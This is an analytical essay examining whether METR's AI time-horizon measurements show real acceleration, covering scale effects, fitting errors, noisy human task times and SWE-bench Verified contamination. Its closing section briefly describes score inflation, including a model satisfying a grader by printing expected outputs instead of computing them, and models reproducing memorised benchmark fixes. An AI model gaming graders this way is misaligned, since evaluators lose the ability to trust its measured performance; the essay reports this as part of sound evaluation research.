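Modest gains in test scores appear as doublings in METR's time horizon. Lewis compared each model's horizon with its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completes, and found that each doubling corresponds to about six percentage points of score. By that rule, a rise from 40% to 70% of tasks completed equals five doublings, a 32-fold increase in the horizon.

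Six points is roughly what we would expect from the mix of tasks in the test suite. The suite has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to less than 30 hours, according to METR's (2026) note on its statistical assumptions. That range contains nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across them, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks, so a model whose horizon doubled would gain about six points.

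A chart of raw scores therefore looks much like a logarithmic chart of horizons. In Lewis's charts, both rise in a roughly straight line until about 2024 and more steeply afterwards. Converting scores into hours makes the growth exponential, but the bend is already there in the raw scores.

The conversion affects how large the gains look. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If twice the horizon means twice the capability, Opus 4.6 added more (426 minutes) than all earlier progress in AI (293 minutes), including the invention of computers, language models and reasoning training. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. But whenever a quantity keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as everything before it. On a logarithmic axis, the step from Opus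 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, the same as a step from 3.5 minutes to 8.6, and it corresponds to about eight points of raw score.

### What a longer task is worth

Lewis suspects that the exponential comes from how people work and not from AI. In his account, the time a person needs for a task depends on the gap between its difficulty and the person's ability:

time = 10^(difficulty − ability).

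One extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time a task takes by ten. If the difficulty AI models can handle rises steadily by a tenth of a unit every month, their time horizon still grows tenfold in ten months.

Research on human test-taking gives this some support. Completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning they form a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, and differences in ability multiply the time instead of adding to it. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. Familiarity with the code presumably explains part of that, but few people would say the engineers were ten times as capable. If Lewis is right, a task's length depends on who does it, so a two-hour task might take a stronger group of people one hour and a weaker group four.

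One can reply that labour is priced by time. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A client pays about twice as much for 16 hours of a programmer's time as for eight, regardless of how the two jobs compare in difficulty. On this view, the exponential growth matters in itself, and taking logarithms hides it. Lewis grants that this reading is reasonable as long as the horizon stands for economic usefulness and not for intelligence.

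The time horizon is an imprecise measure even of usefulness. METR warns that doubling it does not double the amount of work that AI can automate, because a model that needs help half as often tends to fail in more complicated ways. Suppose a project requires 40 human interventions of five minutes each. After the horizon doubles, it might require 20 of eight minutes each, which would reduce the human time by a fifth, from 200 minutes to 160.

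The link between human time and difficulty for AI also varies by type of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, classed 76% of tasks that take people more than two hours as hard for AI agents, but also 44% of those that take less than half an hour. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a task and models' success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. Epoch AI points out that a similar analysis of chess would have given programs of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. An hour of time horizon has a fairly clear meaning for self-contained software tasks like METR's, but it can't serve as a general unit of capability.

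### Small gains per step

A long task usually has many steps, and one bad mistake can ruin it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, built a simple model on this idea. An AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, so its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h).

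Here t is how long the task takes a human, λ is the failure rate per minute, and h is the half-life, which equals ln 2 / λ. Success falls to 50% at t = h, so the half-life is METR's 50% horizon.

At a failure rate of 1% per minute, the horizon is about 69 minutes. At 0.5% it is 139 minutes, and at 0.1% it is more than 11 hours. The chance of getting through any one minute rises only from 99% to 99.9% over this range, while the horizon grows tenfold.

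Which of these numbers better describes the improvement depends on what the user needs. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work at fixed intervals and wants it to be right each time. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can do with tolerable reliability. If the first engineer checks after every four hours' worth of work, then under Ord's model, doubling the horizon from 20 hours to 40 raises the success rate on each four-hour piece from 87% to 93%, and another doubling raises it to 97%. The first engineer's gains shrink, while the length of task the second can hand over doubles each time.

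Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, has not held up well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues had found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. A later analysis let the failure rate change during a task and concluded that it falls. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A falling failure rate means that agents do better than the original model predicted on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

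But a falling failure rate may be an illusion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same success curve as a falling rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. Going from 10-minute tasks to 20-minute ones reduces its success rate by 22%, from 72% to 56%. Going from 80 minutes to 90 reduces it by only 7%, because the agent already fails nearly all the long tasks of the harder kind. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with task length, although it is constant within every task.

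If failures were mostly random accidents, an agent that attempted the same task repeatedly would often succeed once and fail the next time. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent and task length determined the odds. Much of the difference between success and failure therefore comes from the particular task, and a task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Zhao also used repeated attempts to estimate whether the failure rate rises or falls as an agent works through a task. It appears to rise for the five leading models in METR's older data, but this result depends on assumptions that the data can't test, and a loose link between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is could also produce it.

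These disputes concern why small improvements become large gains in task length, but they don't give a reason for the doubling time to change. In the constant-rate model, if the failure rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months. The horizon can double every four months only if the failure rate halves every four months, which is a real acceleration.

### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

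The unit could still produce a false acceleration if a doubling were easier in one part of the scale than in another. Such a part exists, since Nguyen and Fithian found tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes about equally hard for AI. In that study, from October 2026, they estimated each task's difficulty θ from the AIs' results as well as from its length t:

log-odds of success = ability − βθ, where θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + the task's own deviation.

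The function f is a smooth curve that can bend but never falls, whereas METR's method assumes a straight line. The model includes a family effect because METR designed many tasks in groups of similar ones, which tend to be easy or hard together. It also accounts for agreement between repeated attempts, so eight identical failures don't count as eight separate pieces of evidence.

A more flexible curve always fits existing data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks that were not used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the model to four, predicted the AIs' success on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. On all 12 measures they used to score the predictions, their model did better than a variant of METR's method that uses the same slope for every AI. METR had found that this variant predicted best. The improvement came mainly from AIs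 with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the methods gave nearly the same curves.

Outside the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, the fitted curve is close to straight. Within it, an AI can gain nearly four doublings with little improvement. METR's estimates from January 2026 show when the leading models went through this stretch:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) |
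|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 (later revised to 293) |

GPT-4 was already in the flat stretch in early 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well past it two years later. Models crossed most of it between May 2024 and February 2025, when the horizon doubled 3.6 times, or once every 80 days. The flat stretch could have inflated growth the most during those nine months. Epoch AI found that the trend in time horizons changes slope in October 2024, which falls within the same period, so the coincidence needs explaining.

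However, the flat stretch does not explain the whole pattern. The horizon grew by only half a doubling between March 2023 and May 2024, when the models were in the same stretch and doublings should have been just as easy. Growth also stayed faster than its old pace after the models reached the part of the scale where human time and difficulty rise together. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, 1.7 times as fast as the average of 196 days since 2019. If the flat stretch accounts for the entire difference between doubling times of 80 and 113 days, it made growth look 1.4 times as fast as it was for nine months.

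Even that may be too much, because METR's published horizons are less affected by the flat stretch than their name suggests. METR fits one curve to all of an AI's results, so the horizon depends on overall performance and not just on tasks near the 50% mark. That is probably why METR's figures match Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability almost perfectly, and more closely than they match the corrected horizons. METR's chart may record ability well but label it somewhat misleadingly in minutes.

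Even a match this close (R² of 0.996) could hide a bend in the scale that makes steady progress look like acceleration. If the models are spread evenly along the scale and a single bend in the middle causes all the remaining mismatch, METR's horizon could grow about 1.3 times as fast per unit of ability above the bend as below it. That would account for a large part of the 40% acceleration that Epoch AI measured, though nothing shows that the mismatch has this shape.

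### Where the short tasks meet the long ones

Lewis suspects a problem at a different point on the scale, where METR's collection of short tasks meets its collection of longer ones. The suite has 66 very short tasks, each a single action that takes a person seconds, along with 157 longer tasks and five long research problems. The short tasks make up a little more than a quarter of the suite. Lewis found that models' raw scores start to rise faster once they pass about 25%.

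His explanation is that the longer tasks discriminate more sharply between models because they have more steps. In an invented example, real ability rises at a constant rate, but the percentage of the suite's tasks that models solve rises by six points a year until they reach the join and by nine points a year afterwards. With six points per doubling, the horizon doubles once a year before the join and 1.5 times a year after it. If the best models reached the join around 2024, the trend would bend upwards at about that time.

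A result with Opus 4.6 fits this account. When METR counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR fits one curve to both short and long tasks, so failures on short tasks make it shallower. A shallower curve stays above 50% until longer tasks, and because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, there is little data at the far end to correct it. Without the short-task failures, the curve could fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

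METR attributes the problem to models occasionally failing easy tasks, because the standard curve treats such failures as nearly impossible. Lewis thinks the cause is that the tasks come from two collections that need different slopes. The change had a substantial effect only on Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured at the time. Measured in doublings, the three-hour difference is about a third of the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so this flaw may have exaggerated the pace of progress in early 2026.

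The join has two weaknesses as an explanation for the bend in 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so the leading models had already passed the tasks that take seconds. If the join caused the bend, faster growth should have begun then, but the horizon hardly moved for the next 14 months. METR also found that leaving out the short tasks changes its results by less than 10%. An error of that size hardly matters over the nearly eight doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. The join could still distort comparisons with earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons depend on the short tasks. If it makes progress before 2023 look too slow, it exaggerates the contrast with later progress.

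A more direct test would give each task its own discrimination parameter. Nguyen and Fithian used the same value for all tasks, and METR left this test for later work.

### 50% and 80% success

METR also reports 80% horizons, because failing half the time would be unacceptable in most jobs. If models had learned to do longer tasks only unreliably, the 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found that the two grew at about the same rate in models released up to early 2025, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

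This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR computes both numbers from the same curve:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/α),

where α is the curve's steepness. If α is 1, the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon. At an α of about 0.77, it is a sixth. As long as the steepness stays the same, the two horizons must have identical doubling times, whatever the models' real reliability on short tasks. METR's note on limitations says as much: the two are not fully independent estimates.

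The same formula shows why a stricter reliability standard shortens the horizon but doesn't change its growth rate. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of less than a minute at 99%. METR expects similar trends at higher levels of reliability but can't measure them. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

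Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every two months, while Lewis calculates that the 80% horizon grew by only 40%, or one doubling every five months. Both figures are poor guides to the trend because they come from a single pair of models. They are also both affected by the problem with short tasks, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. After METR altered the short-task results, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 almost doubled while the 50% horizon fell. A claim of very fast growth in early 2026 should therefore hold at both thresholds, and the two-month doubling time does not hold at 80%.

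### Why the doubling time changed

Lewis's account of human time can be written as h = h₀ × 2^(kC), where C is capability and k is the number of doublings per unit of capability. A large k makes a small improvement in capability look enormous in hours. But if C rises steadily and k stays the same, the doubling time is constant. On METR's newer set of tasks, the doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Unless these estimates are wrong, either capability has risen faster or k has grown.

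The flat stretch and the join are both ways for k to vary along the scale. There is a further possibility that would grow stronger as models improve. A worker who notices and repairs every mistake could finish a task of any length, so such a worker's horizon would be infinite even though the worker's ability is not. On the way there, doublings have to come faster and faster. In an invented example, a model makes mistakes at a constant rate and the share it repairs rises by ten percentage points a year:

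| Share of mistakes repaired | Mistakes left (per 100 made) | Horizon | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1 hour | |
| 60% | 40 | 1.25 hours | 25% |
| 70% | 30 | 1.67 hours | 33% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.5 hours | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 5 hours | 100% |

Progress would look steady when measured by the share of mistakes repaired, but would appear to accelerate dramatically when measured by the horizon. The model would in fact be able to do much longer tasks.

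METR accepts that this kind of growth is likely at some point, since a fully general AI should have no limit on task length. It is hard to tell whether it has begun. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that a constant doubling time fitted much better than a curve that shoots up towards infinity. The growth since then could mean that models have started to correct more of their own mistakes, but an ordinary speed-up in progress would look the same on the chart.

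## Are time-horizon estimates precise enough to show a change of pace?

Published doubling times for the time horizon range from three to seven months, mostly because they cover different years. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated about seven months for the best models released since 2019, but said the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024. Only six data points supported the faster figure, according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt split the record into shorter periods in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* and got doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point.

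In January 2026 METR enlarged its original suite of 170 tasks to 228 and published doubling times for both versions. The models run up to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and the brackets give 95% intervals where METR published them:

| Models released | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
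| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

196 days and 89 days can both be correct, because a horizon that grew slowly until 2023 and quickly afterwards would produce all three rows. Testing for acceleration requires comparing different periods on the same tasks. The pace since 2023 was 1.2 times the long-run average on the original suite and 1.5 times on the enlarged suite. For models since 2024, it was 1.8 and 2.2 times, respectively. These ratios would be larger if the comparison were with the early years alone, because the long-run average includes the recent years.

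The estimated doubling time is shorter since 2023 in every comparison, but the strength of the evidence depends on the tasks. On the original suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2019 overlaps most of the interval since 2023, so chance could easily explain the difference. On the enlarged suite, the interval since 2023 ends at 161 days, just below the lower end of the long-run interval, so the two don't overlap.

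In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues used a new and much harder task suite to estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). This is shorter than the enlarged suite's estimate for the period since 2023, but longer than its estimate for the period since 2024. The new estimate supports the view that recent progress has been fast, but it isn't evidence that the pace rose again in 2026.

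### What changing the tasks did

METR enlarged its suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models, the horizon grew 34-fold on the original suite and 89-fold on the enlarged one. That adds almost 1.4 doublings over two years for the same two models.

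METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the enlarged suite better overall, and it may well be right. But the faster doubling time still depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

Some of the change came from new software for running the tests. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR found that this effect was small compared with the effect of changing the tasks, and three models tested on the enlarged suite got nearly the same results with either program.

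METR's long-run trend line for the enlarged suite combines old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not run again, with new results for GPT-4 and later models. Time-horizon estimates for the two GPT-4 versions were 35% and 57% lower on the enlarged suite. If estimates for the earlier models would have fallen by similar amounts, the combined line understates progress up to GPT-4 by roughly 0.6 to 1.2 doublings. METR did find the combined line slightly less straight than the old one. An error like this would create a false acceleration, but the bend would appear in 2023, not in October 2024, where Epoch AI found it.

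### Why the top of the scale is loose

To locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs longer tasks that the model mostly fails. Without them, the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of task lengths tested, so the time-horizon estimate is an extrapolation.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours, and the log-odds of success fall by 0.5 with each doubling of task length, which is close to the slope of real curves. A model that solves six of ten 16-hour tasks has log-odds of 0.41 at that length, so its horizon is 0.8 doublings longer, or about 28 hours. Solving one more of the ten would nearly double the horizon, to about 52 hours.

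The published intervals show the same loosening:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.7 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 3.6 |

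Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the task suite could measure. Cotra reports that it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. The interval around its time-horizon estimate is wide enough to include no acceleration. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after Opus 4.5, it would have reached a little over six hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, which is inside the interval. METR points out that errors are partly shared between models, so comparisons are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. That added precision is not enough to support a two-month doubling time that depends on one pair of models.

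The data were already thin before Opus 4.6. In 2025, the best models' horizons rose through the range of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late that year, found only 14 tasks of that length in the original suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours, which were mostly computer-security contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on dangerous security skills, which would mean the horizon partly reflected a safety policy.

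A METR employee replied under the post that many other curves give the same exponential trend. That addresses concerns about the choice of the logistic curve, but it doesn't make up for the lack of tasks. The choice of tasks matters a lot because length is only a rough guide to difficulty. When another reader left out the very short tasks, average success fell with length at almost the same rate, but length explained only 51% of the variation, down from 83%.

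The same weakness affected the estimate for Opus 4.6. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the enlarged suite, most horizons changed by 5–10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of long research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

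By April 2026, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to it in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Errors that grow with ability

METR meant to pick, for each model, the horizon and slope that made the observed successes and failures most likely. But until March 3, 2026, its code also penalized steep slopes by mistake, so every curve came out a little too flat.

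This affected the horizon differently depending on the model's strength. A strong model solves most of the suite, so its curve has to stay high over the short and medium tasks, and if it then falls too gently, it reaches 50% at too long a task. A weak model fails most of the suite, so its curve has to stay low over the long tasks, and a gentle slope puts the 50% point at too short a task. The effect was small for models in between.

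The mistake therefore distorted the trend at both ends. It grew as models approached the top of the suite, making the newest part of the line too steep and creating a false appearance of acceleration.

The error was small. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling. It had a smaller effect on older models and tended to raise the horizons of the weakest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. METR also revised the horizon for Opus 4.5, to 293 minutes, so the step between the two models shrank from 1.4 doublings to 1.3. The doubling time since 2023 hardly changed. Metavert gives it as 131 days in January and 129 days in October 2026, the latter with an interval of 104 to 158.

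Noise in the human times may cause a larger error of the same kind. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose recorded times are too long. Only the newest models solve these tasks, so their time horizons are overestimated.

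METR tried to estimate how noise in the task lengths affects the horizons by adding more noise, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The adjustment lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes on the enlarged suite. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, half a year later, the doubling time is about 3.4 months using Opus 4.6's published horizon and 5.4 months using its adjusted one.

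METR warns against relying on these numbers because it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. A cruder check that counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%. Even so, this kind of noise could account for much of the apparent speed-up in early 2026. It matters little for 2024, when no model was near the top of the suite.

### Who timed the tasks, and how

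In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin disputes the common use of METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. He objects that the human task times are often guesses instead of measurements, that the tasks are unlike real work, and that AI companies tune their models for tests of this type.

Many of the human times are guesses. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of METR's tasks as having no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. The share is much higher among the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. In the enlarged suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The original suite had fewer than half as many tasks of that length, but six of them had human times.

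METR had conceded much of this in its note on the measure's limitations. It defends the trend on the grounds that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the guesses overstated the length of long tasks by a factor of two relative to short ones, the error would be one doubling in 13, which would change the overall slope by less than 8%.

That defence works for the long-run pace but not for a change in pace. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the long tasks could misstate the acceleration in 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by only 2.4 doublings. If one of those doublings came from overestimated task lengths, the doubling time for those nine months would be about 190 days instead of 113, which is almost exactly the long-run average. This is close to a worst case, since METR fits each horizon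 to the whole suite, not just the longest tasks. The estimates could equally be too short, and then the real acceleration would be larger than measured.

#### Carrying the uncertainty through

In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler published the most complete check so far of how the human task times affect the trend. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. The reanalysis instead accounted for the uncertainty from tasks with few timed attempts, people who tried and failed, and tasks that no one completed, and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

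Including uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%, because the choice of tasks was already the main source of uncertainty. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because someone who gives up after three hours would have needed more than three to finish. METR had left these attempts out because it considered that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest had the largest, the difference would add just 0.2 doublings to the whole trend.

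No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, even when the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3. This supports the estimate of the average pace, but it is weaker evidence about whether the pace has changed, because an error confined to the longest tasks can distort the last year of a trend while barely affecting the six-year average.

ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test one such bias, that more skilled people may have done the harder tasks. Suppose an ordinary professional needs eight hours for a hard task, but the person METR timed needed four. If ordinary professionals did the easier tasks, the recorded gap between easy and hard tasks is one doubling too small, and the chart understates any acceleration. METR's practice of using only successful attempts probably has the same effect, because slower people are more likely to give up on the hardest tasks.

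There is also a reason to suspect the opposite. METR discloses that the people it timed on software tasks had more experience than those it timed on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. *How to game the METR plot* lists tasks of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours, most of them from machine learning and cybersecurity. If less experienced people are slower, the recorded times in that range are too long, and models' estimated time horizons rose too much as they passed through it in 2025. Nobody has measured either effect, so it would be a mistake to count the possible bias as evidence for acceleration.

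### Realism and other domains

METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, whereas most work has neither property. METR accepts that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole. It also says that developers can train models on anything a computer can score. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which it considers hard.

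This is a serious objection to reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of someone's job. But it makes the measured pace too high only if the gap between test and job performance is growing, as would happen if companies trained more and more heavily on tasks like METR's. If models always manage tasks one-tenth as long at work as in the test suite, the doubling time is the same in both.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same trend in other kinds of tasks, including self-driving, computer use and science questions. Time horizons differed widely, and those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Growth rates were broadly similar, though METR calls each individual benchmark fairly noisy.

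In a comment reproduced by Transformer, Witkin argues that this agreement isn't independent support because the other benchmarks share METR's faults: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are just as artificial, and companies tune their models for all of the benchmarks. I think he is right that the agreement adds less than the number of benchmarks suggests. But guessed times alone are unlikely to explain it, because different annotators working on different tasks would have to make errors that grow at similar rates. Tuning is a more likely explanation, since one company's training can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

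### What the harder suite settles

METR began work on harder tasks well before the old ones became too easy to measure the best models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates take people eight hours or less, and that the best models could already complete many of them. Kinniment and colleagues published robustness checks and diagnostics of the horizon fit with their results from the harder suite.

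Longer tasks are useful mainly because they can separate hypotheses that the old suite could not. A horizon of five hours in November 2025 would reach 40 hours a year later if it doubled every four months, and 320 hours, or eight working weeks, if it doubled every two. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases with a suite whose longest task takes less than 30 hours, because a model at either level would solve nearly everything in it.

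The estimate of 3.6 months also makes it less likely that a fast recent pace is an artifact of the 228 older tasks. It does not support a doubling time of two months, although a line fitted over several years might not show a change in the last few months.

Doubts about the human times remain and may even be stronger, because Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. Timing several professionals on a job of many weeks would be very expensive, and if some gave up halfway, METR would again face the problem of failed attempts. The open-ended tasks partly address Witkin's complaint about realism, and models did badly on those that needed judgment.

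Harder tasks also cannot improve the estimate of the pace before 2023, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 would fail all of them. Any comparison with that period still depends on METR's earliest and simplest tasks.

### Levels and pace

The time horizons of the newest models are very uncertain. METR's lead author wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The published estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but fitting other reasonable curves, using only the private tasks, or adjusting for noise mostly gives less, often seven or eight hours. Conventions for timing people add uncertainty to every model's estimate.

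The pace is easier to measure if the period is long enough. Suppose each horizon could be wrong by one doubling in either direction, as was typical before Opus 4.6. If the errors are unrelated, the growth between two models is uncertain by about 1.4 doublings. A change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time adds 1.3 doublings in one year, 2.6 in two and 3.9 in three. With two models a year apart, the change would be smaller than the uncertainty, but after two or three years it should be clear. Using all the models in between makes a change easier to detect.

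By this calculation, the data are good enough to show that the horizon has grown quickly since 2023. The size of the acceleration also depends on the earlier pace, which is less certain than it looks. METR says the long-run slope hardly depends on whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, but the size of the acceleration does. If it was half a second, reaching GPT-4's 3.5 minutes took 8.7 doublings, or one every 5.6 months, and the doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023 is a 1.3-fold speed-up. If it was three seconds, there were 6.1 doublings, or one every eight months, and the speed-up is 1.9-fold.

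The shape of the trend is even harder to determine. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different trends to the enlarged suite's results and scored them on how well they predicted held-out data. All four did about equally well on past data but gave very different forecasts, so the data could not show whether growth was getting steadily faster.

The enlarged suite is of almost no use for assessing the acceleration that began around October 2025. METR can't use its tasks to reliably measure the horizons of the models that could show the acceleration. The two known errors that grow with ability, the coding mistake and the noise in the longest task times, also made the newest models look better than they were.

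## Do scores rise faster than ability?

A model's score can rise without a matching gain in ability. If test questions or answers are in the training data, the model may simply remember them. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers train on huge amounts of public text and many tests are public. Developers can also train a model on exercises that resemble a test in format or subject. The model learns from these exercises, but its score rises more than its ability at other work of the same kind. A model can also satisfy the grader without doing the task, for example by writing a program that prints the expected outputs instead of computing them.

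Inflated scores create a false appearance of acceleration only if the inflation started growing, or started growing faster, at about the time measured progress sped up.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each comes from a report of a bug or missing feature that programmers later resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix, which must then pass tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should now pass, while others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

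In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models or flaws in the problems.

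OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and asked at least six experienced engineers to review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests require a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. For example, the tests for one problem cover three bugs in a mathematics library, but the description mentions only one of them.

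The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. Tests that are too strict lower scores, so they can't explain a speed-up. A model that solved every other problem and failed all 82 would score about 84%, so as models approached that level, their progress would look slower than it was.

### What the models remembered

The faulty problems also exposed the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One involves the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

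OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, with 15 turns to try different prompts. All three models reproduced details that they could have learned only in training. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced parts of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. But its results don't show whether models remember more than they did in 2024, because all three models it tested came out in late 2025 and it reported no such test of older ones. A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out without having seen it.

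The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so memory may have added about six percentage points to GPT-5.2's score, as much as the best score had gained in six months. The true figure could be higher, because on ordinary problems nobody can tell a remembered fix from one the model worked out. But if earlier models remembered some of the same fixes, memory inflated the rise in scores by less than it inflated GPT-5.2's own score.

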